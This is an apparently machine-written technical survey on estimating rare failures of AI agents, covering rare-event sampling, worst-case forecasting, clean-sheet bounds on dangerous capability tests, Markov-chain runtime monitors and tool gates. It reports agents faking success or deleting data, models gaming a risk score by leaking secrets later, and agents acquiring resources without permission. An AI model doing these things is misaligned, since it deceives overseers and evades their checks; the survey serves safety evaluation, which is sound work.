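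Changing the inputs instead of the agent avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose the agent skips the identity check in 20% of conversations with the 0.5% of customers who claim to be writing for a sick relative, and never with anyone else. The overall failure rate is then 0.1%, and measuring it to within about 10% by direct sampling takes 100,000 runs. If the tester makes half of the simulated customers use the claim, each failure has a weight of 0.005/0.5, or 0.01, and 900 runs give the same precision. The agent, tools and model are unchanged, and the tester knows the weights from having chosen the mix of customers. But this method helps only when rare inputs cause the failures, and the tester must know or discover which inputs those are.

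### Splitting a rare failure into stages

*Multilevel splitting* also leaves the agent unaltered. It treats a rare failure as a series of less rare steps, as Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain, and multiplies their probabilities:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(failure | last stage).

Suppose a wrong refund requires the agent to offer the wrong card (5% of runs), then to issue the refund call after the customer agrees (5% of those), and then to get past the rule check (4% of those). This happens in one run in 10,000. The tester does 1,000 runs and saves the 50 or so in which the agent offers the wrong card. The tester then restarts 1,000 runs from copies of those saved points and saves the ones that reach the refund call. Finally, the tester restarts 1,000 runs from copies of these and counts how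 many get past the rule check. If the copies were independent, these 3,000 partial runs would give an estimate with a typical error of about 25%. Direct sampling would need about 160,000 full runs to match that. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same run share their earlier steps.

According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies the method to communication networks, the tester needs a measure of progress towards the failure and a simulator that can save its complete state and restart from it. A tester could save and restart a simulated shop by storing the database, the conversation and the simulated customer's state, but couldn't return a live payment service to an earlier state. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) already copies an agent's environment at decision points and continues from each copy, but does so to train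 a controller that picks better actions.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a form of splitting to single answers. The program writes many answers at once and pauses every few tokens to group the unfinished ones by how likely each seems to end in failure. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some in large groups, keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but poor groups make it less precise.

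The gains so far are modest. On a task where a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, a version that used the model's internal activity to form the groups was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while one that used only a toxicity score was less than half as efficient. Liu and colleagues report average errors as low as 1%, but these are averages over 40 repetitions, and single estimates were typically off by more than the true value. The reference figure came from only about 13 toxic stories. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, average errors for three types of request were 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. The probabilities there were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which direct sampling could measure with little compute.

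Splitting makes it easier to change the definition of failure after testing. If a shop later decides that refunds to expired cards also count as failures, it can recount the same weighted runs, because the real agent produced them. Runs from an altered agent may contain almost no examples of the new failure. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, their method's average error stayed around 1% to 2% in most versions, while the errors of two importance sampling methods rose to about 60%.

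For agents, splitting looks more promising than altering the model, because an agent pauses between actions and a tester can restart a closed model from a saved conversation. Evidence for this is still missing. *SCARCE* (2026) presents a staged method for estimating the rate of successful attacks across a population of users, and describes direct sampling as infeasible for multi-turn conversations, but its clearest accuracy figures are for recognising handwritten digits. Choosing the stages is also hard, since an agent can issue a wrong refund without first showing any sign of progress towards one.

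Methods for estimating rare events can also differ in whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate. Parulekar and Liu estimated how often random inputs would make small models produce a particular next token, with true probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Searches over the inputs often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. An older method that works on the model's internal activity tended to overestimate, while their own splitting method had less bias. The overestimating method could score better when they penalised underestimates heavily. An underestimate is usually the worse mistake for a safety certificate, but a method that tends to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound.

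### Forecasting the worst request from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict how risky the worst request in a large deployment will be. They start from the probability of failure on each test request, which may be one in 1,000 or one in a million even if the request never failed in the test. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to the larger number of requests in deployment.

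The method converts each failure probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is high:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst score among n requests should be near the score that one request in n exceeds, so they set S = 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

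For example, suppose the fitted line puts the riskiest of 100 refund requests at a failure probability of 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 at 1%. −ln p then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight in ψ, −ln p falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in requests. The forecast failure probability is 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, 13% for the riskiest of 100,000 and 26% for the riskiest of a million.

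The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk from any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of the tests, they measured risk as the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its token probabilities without sampling. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

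The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. Its average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would fail more often than not.

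Schwarzer and Niekum analysed why such forecasts fail. Some of the error is noise, because the line depends on only a few scores, and some arises because the tail may curve away from the line. The most dangerous error occurs when the test contains no example of a rare type of request. If one customer in 5,000 uses the sick-relative story, a test of 500 requests has a 90% chance of including none, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about 20. The line then describes only the other customers. They tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

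Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a related forecast, and the combination predicted the worst risk among unseen requests well. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random between the test and the simulated deployment, so almost every original request had versions in both. They therefore tested the forecast on new wordings but on hardly any new requests.

To use this method on an agent, a tester needs a failure probability for each request, which can't be computed directly for a full run as it can for one sentence. Estimating probabilities near 0.1% for 1,000 requests could take millions of runs. Only the highest scores affect the line, so the tester can stop early on requests that look safe, as Jones and colleagues suggest. Their tests of misaligned actions used multiple-choice questions, which are much easier to score than an agent's work.

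### Training models whose worst failures are easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a set of inputs at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. However, a model could become more predictable by failing more often. When they trained with a fixed split and no safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

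In one experiment, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a password secret. A few of the prompts were attacks designed for that model, rare enough that a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. One kind of training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model hadn't seen, while training only to reduce the risk reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

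The experiment closest to an agent used a program that moves through a grid and must avoid traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, but simply training the program to do its task better reduced it by a factor of 15. On the toxic prompts from real users, a gentler version of the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. This is useful, but it reduces the typical error itself by less than half.

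An auditor should be cautious about a model trained this way, because the training optimises the same score the auditor would use. A model could learn to lower its score by leaking the password later in its reply, in text the score doesn't cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. They recommend such checks with measures not used in training, and an auditor could reasonably require them.

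### Measuring how severe the worst runs are

A failure probability counts a $5 mistake the same as a $5,000 mistake. The average loss per run reflects the amounts, but averaging over many harmless runs can still obscure rare large losses. The table compares two refund agents with the same average loss.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | $10 in 10% of runs | $1,000 in 0.1% of runs |
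| Average loss per run | $1 | $1 |
| 99th percentile of losses | $10 | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of runs | $10 | $100 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of runs | $10 | $1,000 |

The 99th percentile, which finance calls the *value at risk*, is the loss that at most 1% of runs exceed. Agent B looks harmless by this measure because its losses all fall beyond that point. The *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 1% of runs. It includes the losses beyond the percentile, so it distinguishes the two agents. Schwarzer and Niekum cite researchers who have used CVaR to train programs that avoid large losses.

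The worst 1% of a 1,000-run test is only ten runs, so estimates of CVaR can be very inaccurate. Agent B has no loss in 37% of such tests, which gives an estimate of $0. Another 37% contain one loss and give the correct $100, and most of the rest give $200 or $300.

Importance sampling can help here too. The tester takes the altered version's runs in order, starting with the largest loss, until their weights, divided by the total number of runs, add up to 1%. The estimate is the weighted average of those losses. The weakness described earlier is more serious here, because a type of failure that the altered version rarely produces may also cause the largest loss.

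Whether 1% is the right cutoff depends on how many requests the shop handles. At 10,000 requests a day, the worst 1% is 100 runs a day, which the shop may accept as routine. If it is more worried about the worst run of the month, it needs the average over roughly the worst 0.0003% of runs, and no ordinary test will include enough of those runs to measure it.

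## How risk adds up over many attempts and long tasks

A shop runs its refund agent thousands of times a day, so a small risk per run can become a large one. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

If the agent sends money to a stranger in one run out of 10,000, the chance of at least one such payment in 10,000 runs is 63%. A shop with 10,000 requests a day faces that risk every day, and over three days the risk rises to 95%. To keep the chance of one such payment in a year below 1%, the shop would need a failure rate under about 3 in a billion.

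By the same formula, a test with no failures gives little assurance about a deployment of the same size. After n runs without a failure, p could still be as high as its 95% upper bound, and at that rate the next n runs would have a 95% chance of including a failure. To certify with the same confidence that the chance of any failure in deployment is at most 5%, the tester needs about 58 failure-free test runs for every deployment run.

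### When failures share a cause

The expected number of failures is np whether or not the runs are independent, but a shared cause makes failures cluster. Suppose the refund agent sends money to a stranger only on days when the order database returns old records. This happens on one day in 100, and the agent then makes the mistake in 1% of runs. The average failure rate is still one in 10,000, and the shop still expects an average of one wrong refund a day, but the errors now come about 100 at a time, on the days with old records. The chance of at least one wrong refund on a given day falls from 63% with independent runs to 1%, while the standard deviation of the daily count rises from 1 to about 10.

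If a problem occurs on only 1% of days, a one-day test has a 99% chance of missing it, however many runs the test includes. If the tester ran the agent 30,000 times that day and saw no failures, the usual calculation would still put the failure rate at or below one in 10,000. To show that fewer than 1% of days have the problem, the tester would need 299 days without a failure, with enough runs each day to detect the problem if it were present. It usually takes less work to guess what could make many runs fail together and simulate it, for example by making the test database return old records.

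Problems with a model's provider are a shared cause of failure. In a pilot for *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), three models on free accounts reached their daily request limit after finishing the short tasks but before the long ones, which made their success rates look up to 15% better than they were. Two other models were unavailable throughout because the researchers had set up only one provider for each.

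Some data suggest that runs launched together aren't much more alike than runs launched separately, but the evidence is weak. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared the two using public records from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and found no clear difference. The comparison would have detected an extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

### What a clean sheet implies about a campaign

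For dangerous tasks, testers worry that the agent will succeed. Before releasing a model, a developer may check whether an agent could set up its own infrastructure or acquire resources without permission. Agents rarely complete such tasks from start to finish, so testers divide each task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. They run the agent several times on each milestone, starting from the state it would be in if it had passed the earlier ones. If every run fails, the record is a *clean sheet*.

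A determined agent, or someone using it, can try many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a clean sheet implies about a *campaign*, a series of up to B attempts. Each attempt is one try at one milestone in the task, and a success takes the agent to the next milestone. The result depends heavily on what a failed attempt erases. A failure might send the agent back to the beginning, for example because a security team shuts down everything it has built. Or the agent might lose only that attempt and try the same milestone again.

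For k milestones with success probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the chance of completing the task within B attempts is at most

(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ if every failure restarts the task, and

C(B, k) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ if the agent keeps all progress,

where C(B, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from B.

For example, an agent might have ten attempts in total to pass four milestones, each with a probability of 0.01. If every failure restarts the task, the agent needs four successes in a row. That run can end on any of the seven attempts from the fourth to the tenth. Each possibility has a probability of at most 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, so the total is at most 7 in 100 million. If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can fall on any four of the ten attempts, which gives 210 combinations and a bound of about 2 in a million, 30 times higher.

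The gap widens quickly with more attempts. The next table gives the probability of completion when attempts are independent, including a case where the agent saves its progress after the second milestone.

| Attempts | Every failure restarts the task | One checkpoint, halfway | All progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 in 100 million | 3 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 5 in 100,000 | 1.8% |
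| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 99% |

As long as the risk is small, it grows in proportion to B under full restart, to B² with one checkpoint halfway, and to B⁴ when the agent keeps all its progress.

In practice the tester doesn't know the milestone probabilities and has only a record with no successes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work through a published example in which two early Gemini models each failed ten times at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the tester can rule out any set of probabilities that would produce one model's 40 failures less than 2.5% of the time. Among the remaining sets, the product of the four probabilities is largest when they all equal the value of p that solves (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025. This gives p = 8.8% and a maximum product of about 6 in 100,000.

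If every failure restarts the task, the first formula then puts the risk of completion below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same forty failed tests are enough to certify only 10 attempts.

Additional testing helps much more under full restart than when the agent keeps its progress. Doubling the number of failed tests per milestone from 10 to 20 raises the certified number of attempts from 169 to 2,427 under full restart, but only from 10 to 19 when the agent keeps its progress. Certifying a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts would take about 1,200 failed tests under full restart and about 16 million when progress is kept. A developer therefore needs evidence of how much progress a failure erases, as well as the test results.

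Published results with zero successes often don't give enough information for this calculation, and they differ in how much evidence they provide. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how developers report them. An OpenAI result counted repeated runs of one task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. A Google report on Gemini allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task's complexity.

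### The assumption that the tests don't check

The certificate assumes that an attempt in deployment is no more likely to succeed than a test at the same milestone, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The milestone tests provide no evidence for this. An agent that reached the third milestone on its own may have useful notes that were missing from the state the testers prepared. It may also learn from its failures, so that its fiftieth attempt is better than its first. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found milestone tests can understate how often agents complete a whole task. The bounds also fail if the agent can skip a milestone or find another route.

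Multiplying success rates from separate tests can underestimate the risk, even if attempts in deployment are no more successful on average than attempts in testing, because attempts in the same campaign may share a hidden condition. Suppose the target computer still has its factory password in 1% of campaigns, and every attempt succeeds in those campaigns and fails in all others. A test of any milestone on a fresh target then succeeds 1% of the time. For a task with two milestones and two attempts, assuming independence gives a completion probability of 0.01², or one in 10,000. The true probability is 1%, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

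With four milestones, the true probability is still 1%, while assuming independence would give one in 100 million. The forty failed tests are then evidence only about how common the hidden condition is, and they support an upper limit of 8.8% on the risk of completion, even for a campaign of four attempts. The shared cause here makes it more likely that all the milestones succeed, which is more dangerous than its effect in the refund example, where it reduced the chance of any failure on a given day.

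A clean result is most convincing when the milestones require different skills and have different defences, so that passing one is little evidence that an agent will pass the next. Testers can also run some campaigns from beginning to end and check whether agents that pass one milestone do better at the next than agents that start there.

### How success falls with task length

If a task has H steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability r, the task succeeds with probability rᴴ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 95% of five-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks.

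Khanal and colleagues measured how success falls as tasks get longer, using 396 tasks grouped by how long a person would need to do them. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each task in two agent programs, for 23,392 episodes in total. The table shows results from the simpler program. The scores for each type of work include partial credit.

| Time a person needs | Average success rate | Software score | Web research score | Document score |
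|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Success on software tasks fell by half as tasks got longer, while success on document tasks hardly changed. A document task that takes a person about an hour may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25, so human time is only a rough guide to how long a task is for an agent. The decline also varied by model. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 80% on the longest, and Qwen3 30B fell from 76% to 34%. Limits on the number of steps and the amount of text in each run may account for some of the failures on long tasks.

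Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant failure rate per step would predict. That conclusion depends on how much longer the long tasks are. For Qwen3 30B, they assumed that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes are about four times as long as the shortest ones, which predicts a success rate of 33%, against 22% observed. But those tasks take a person at least six times as long as the shortest ones, and a ratio of six would predict 19%, which is below the observed rate. Their explanation, that errors at different steps are correlated, is also doubtful. For a given error rate per step, correlation makes error-free runs more likely, just as it made the dangerous campaign more likely to succeed.

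### Whether risk rises or falls during a task

A certificate for short tasks would extend to long ones if the failure rate per minute of work were constant. Ord (2025) proposed this as the simplest explanation of METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord (2026) withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis had found that success on long tasks falls more slowly than a constant rate predicts. Ord concluded that the failure rate per minute declines as an agent gets further into a task.

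Zhao shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate of 5% per minute on half of its tasks and 0.1% per minute on the other half. It will complete about 50% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The curve flattens because nearly all successes on longer tasks come from the easier half, even though the failure rate per minute on each task stays constant.

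Repeated runs can help show whether risk rises during a task. If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. In the example, both figures are 44%. If pairs of one-hour runs succeed together more often than single two-hour runs succeed, the risk probably rises during the task.

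In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose results clearly pointed to a falling risk. In an older set of runs, the results for the five most capable models all pointed to a rising risk. The newer data are less clear, and the effect disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated. Even a clear result could instead mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people.

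Testing the same task at several lengths avoids that problem. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had nine older models follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded on chains of two and four links, but succeeded 87% of the time with eight links and 13% with sixteen. With a constant failure rate per link, it would have succeeded about 75% of the time with sixteen. Across the study's long tasks, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. This drop is weaker evidence of rising risk, because agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so an earlier error had already spoiled many of the later steps.

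Results on short tasks are a poor basis for certifying an agent on long ones, especially at high reliability. According to Ord, two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. There is little data on long tasks to help choose between such curves. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

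### When retries and checkpoints help

Keeping progress after a failed step makes an agent more likely to complete a long task, whether the task is useful or dangerous. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success. Without retries, the agent completes it 35% of the time. If the agent can make 12 attempts at individual steps, two more than the minimum, it succeeds 42% of the time when every failure restarts the task and 89% when it keeps its progress. With 20 attempts, the figures are 70% and almost 100%. A developer who adds checkpoints to make an agent more useful should recalculate any safety claim that assumed full restarts.

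Retries can only help on tasks that the agent sometimes completes. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could raise its success rate to about two thirds at most.

Retries also help less when failures share a cause. If the refund agent fails 10% of the time for independent reasons, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.1%. If half of those failures come from outages that last for hours, the chance that three quick attempts all fail is still about 5%. Waiting before the next attempt or switching to another provider is then more useful than trying more often.

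*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for an agent to recover from failed submissions on 82 long engineering tasks. After each failure, the agent learned which requirement it had missed. It could continue from where it was, restart with notes on its earlier attempts, or return both its files and its conversation to an earlier point of its choice. With GPT-5.4, continuing solved 62% of the tasks, restarting solved more, and returning to an earlier point solved the most. A mistake early in a long task can leave damaged files and wrong ideas in the conversation, and both remain if the agent continues.

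Those agents had a reliable checker to detect their failures. Without one, an agent may never retry a failed task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that even runs scored as solved sometimes deleted data or faked their success. Zhuang and colleagues' system also can't undo anything outside the agent's own files, such as a message to a customer or a payment.

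The difficult case for the refund agent is a refund call that times out. The payment service may have failed before doing anything, may still be working, or may have sent the money before its records show it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how agents handle this situation, using software tasks instead of payments. The agent can safely repeat the call in all three cases if it reuses the original *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If it uses a new key, repeating the call creates a duplicate in the last two cases.

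*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking the records before retrying makes agents more reliable, but the check can miss a refund that is still on its way. Reusing the key is safer, provided the agent does so and the service still recognises it. In Liu, Liu and Lu's tests of whether an extra, invalid key confuses agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the right key every time. GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in all 40 tests that showed only the right key, but in 10 of 40 when the prompt also listed an invalid one as a "Candidate recovery key".

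In an earlier study that the paper cites, agents could take several steps to recover. When the original action went through late, GPT-5.6 Sol created a duplicate 65% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 25% of the time. Agents repeated a late action with its original key 432 times, and none of those repeats created a duplicate.

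## Guarantees from learned models and from rules enforced on every run

Counting failures in sampled runs shows how often a refund agent fails, but not how likely it is to fail from the current point in a conversation. A simplified model built from recorded runs can estimate that risk at each point. Counting also can't show that a failure never happens, because even a million clean runs are compatible with a small failure rate. The surrounding program can exclude some failures altogether by enforcing a rule.

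### A refund agent with three states

A *Markov chain* is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. The next move depends only on the current state. As Bhardwaj notes, nobody can list every state of an agent that works in free text, but a tester can group everything that happens in a run into a few abstract states, which discards most of the detail.

The rule that no refund may take effect before an identity check needs only three states: *unverified*, *verified* and *breach*, where a breach is a refund to an unverified customer. Suppose the shop's recordings contain 1,000 exchanges with unverified customers. The customer remains unverified in 500, the agent verifies the customer in 490, and it issues a refund without verification in 10. The estimated probabilities of these outcomes are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. A breach can no longer occur once the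 customer is verified.

Let x be the probability that a run starting in *unverified* ever reaches *breach*. After one exchange, the run has either reached it (0.01) or is back where it started (0.50), so

x = 0.01 + 0.50x, which gives x = 0.02.

In model checking, the question "what is the probability that the run eventually reaches a breach?" is written P=? [F breach]. A requirement has a limit in place of the question mark. For example, P≥0.95 [G ¬breach] means that the probability of the run never reaching a breach is at least 95%. This chain meets that requirement.

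The chain can also be used to estimate the effect of a change. If a better login page let the agent verify customers in 69% of exchanges, and the risk per exchange stayed at 1%, x would fall to 0.01/0.70, or 1.4%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives general formulas for such estimates and recommends using the results to decide which changes are worth a new test.

A *Markov decision process* adds choices that have no fixed probability, such as what the customer does. Suppose a customer can press for a quick refund, which raises the risk of a breach to 10% per exchange and still leaves the customer unverified half the time. A customer who always presses gets an unverified refund with probability 0.10/0.50, or 20%. A model checker, which does these calculations, would report a maximum of 20% and a minimum of 2%. This range covers every mixture of the two behaviours, but no behaviour outside the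 model.

### Predicting a violation during the run

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain to warn of danger while an agent is still working. In its main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three yes-or-no questions define the state: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time has run out. With n questions there are at most 2ⁿ states, and the researchers remove combinations that make no sense.

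They estimate the transition probabilities from recorded runs. So that a move missing from the recordings doesn't count as impossible, they add 1 to the count of every move that could occur:

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of all recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of different moves possible from i.

During a run, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ. It either halts the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. With θ = 0.9, for example, a state with an 86% chance of staying safe triggers a warning that identifies the rule, the state and the dangerous move. The agent then decides how to respond.

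The table shows results for a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt if θ < 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt if θ < 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt if θ < 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt if θ < 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if θ < 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The monitor acts when the estimated chance of staying safe is below the number in the left-hand column. The strictest halting rule removed 94% of the unsafe runs but also 82% of the completed tasks, so it barely distinguished dangerous runs from good ones. Warnings removed 65% of the unsafe runs but only 20% of the completed tasks, which was better on both measures than halting at 0.5.

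Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor gave a warning before every violation. At a threshold of 0.7, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the average warning times in the seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, with three under a second.

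Learning theory gives the number of recorded runs that would put the chain's answer within 10 percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues calculate 530 to 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving, they calculate 185 to 1,016 runs under a weaker guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks. They used 30 runs per task or scenario, and say they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful, not to certify the chains.

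Counting outcomes over 185 runs is also enough to estimate a single probability that precisely, by Hoeffding's bound. By this analysis, a learned chain doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for certification. It does, however, give a separate estimate for every state, which a monitor needs and a plain count can't provide.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates a Markov decision process while the agent works and rechecks it periodically. In the worked example, an agent repairs software, and a developer defines its states by hand, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". The checker calculates the maximum probability of a successful repair and the minimum expected number of steps. A very high number of steps suggests that the agent is repeating steps without making progress.

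*AgentGuard* is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no measurements of its accuracy. Its success figure is a maximum, calculated as if the agent always picked the best available action. A forecast for the actual agent should be based on how often it picks each action.

### What the abstract states leave out

A Markov chain treats every visit to a state alike. Suppose the refund agent never gives in to a customer's first two requests to skip the identity check, but gives in to 10% of later ones. If later requests make up a tenth of those in the recordings, a chain learned from the recordings assigns a 1% risk to every request. If a fraudster who never verifies their identity asks 20 times, the chain predicts a breach with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. The true probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

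The tester could fix this by including in the state whether the customer has already asked twice. But the tester has to know which parts of the history matter, and each such addition can double the number of states, which leaves fewer recorded moves for each. *ATLAS* (2026) automates some of this work. A language model sorts raw events into categories, and a learning algorithm then separates states when the recorded behaviour that follows them differs.

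Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their error bounds cover errors from having too few runs, but not errors from states that omit relevant history.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests whether a chain leaves out relevant history by checking whether the previous state helps predict the next move once the current state is known. In 15 simulated datasets where it did, this test rejected the chain every time. A second test, which compared the number of steps in successful runs with the chain's prediction, never rejected it, so a chain can reproduce the length of runs and still be wrong about the steps within them. The first test looks back only one extra state, so it could miss the effect of something the customer wrote ten steps earlier. The evidence for the method comes from simulated runs, not from raw agent recordings such as those from τ-bench.

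Chains also give unreliable probabilities for moves that never occur in the recordings. Suppose a state has three possible next states, one of which is a breach, and none of the 30 recorded moves from that state leads to the breach. Wang and colleagues' formula gives the breach a probability of 1/33, or 3%, while the plain count gives 0. At 95% confidence, the data are consistent with any probability up to 9.5%. For a rare, serious failure, the estimate therefore depends mainly on the choice of formula. The chain has no data for states that no recorded run visited.

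### Exact probabilities for short texts

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, take transition probabilities directly from the language model instead of estimating them from recordings. Each state represents one particular text. At each step, they follow the most likely tokens until these have a combined probability of, say, 80%, or until they reach a maximum number of tokens. They assign the remaining probability to an end state that they don't explore.

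The number of states still grows very quickly. One calculation found that a sentence beginning "The player won because" would lean towards male terms 3.65% of the time. For five tokens from Mistral-7B, a small model, it involved about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours.

That figure is exact only for the part of the tree they explored. If each step keeps just 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or 33%, and leave 67% unexplored, so the true figure could in principle be as high as about 70%.

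For an agent, the method is more practical on a single short decision. With access to token probabilities, a tester could calculate the chance that the refund agent writes "Mastercard" instead of "gift card" at a given point in a given conversation. The tester would still have to estimate the chance of reaching that conversation by sampling.

### Rules that hold on every run

A refund tool that rejects every call for an unverified customer can provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on probabilities. If money can leave the shop only through this tool, and the tool always checks correctly, then no run contains a refund to an unverified customer, regardless of the model, the temperature or what a fraudster writes.

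Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call such a check a *gate*:

g(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or reject.

They added four gates to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the cancellation tool will cancel a ticket even if the airline's policy forbids it. Without the gates, 78% of the observed failures of an agent based on GPT-4o-mini left the database wrong and produced no error message. The gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that test.

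Gates can raise success because a blocked call leaves the database intact, and the agent receives the reason for the block and can try something else. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked at least one call, success rose from 14% to 33%, so two thirds of those runs still failed with the gates.

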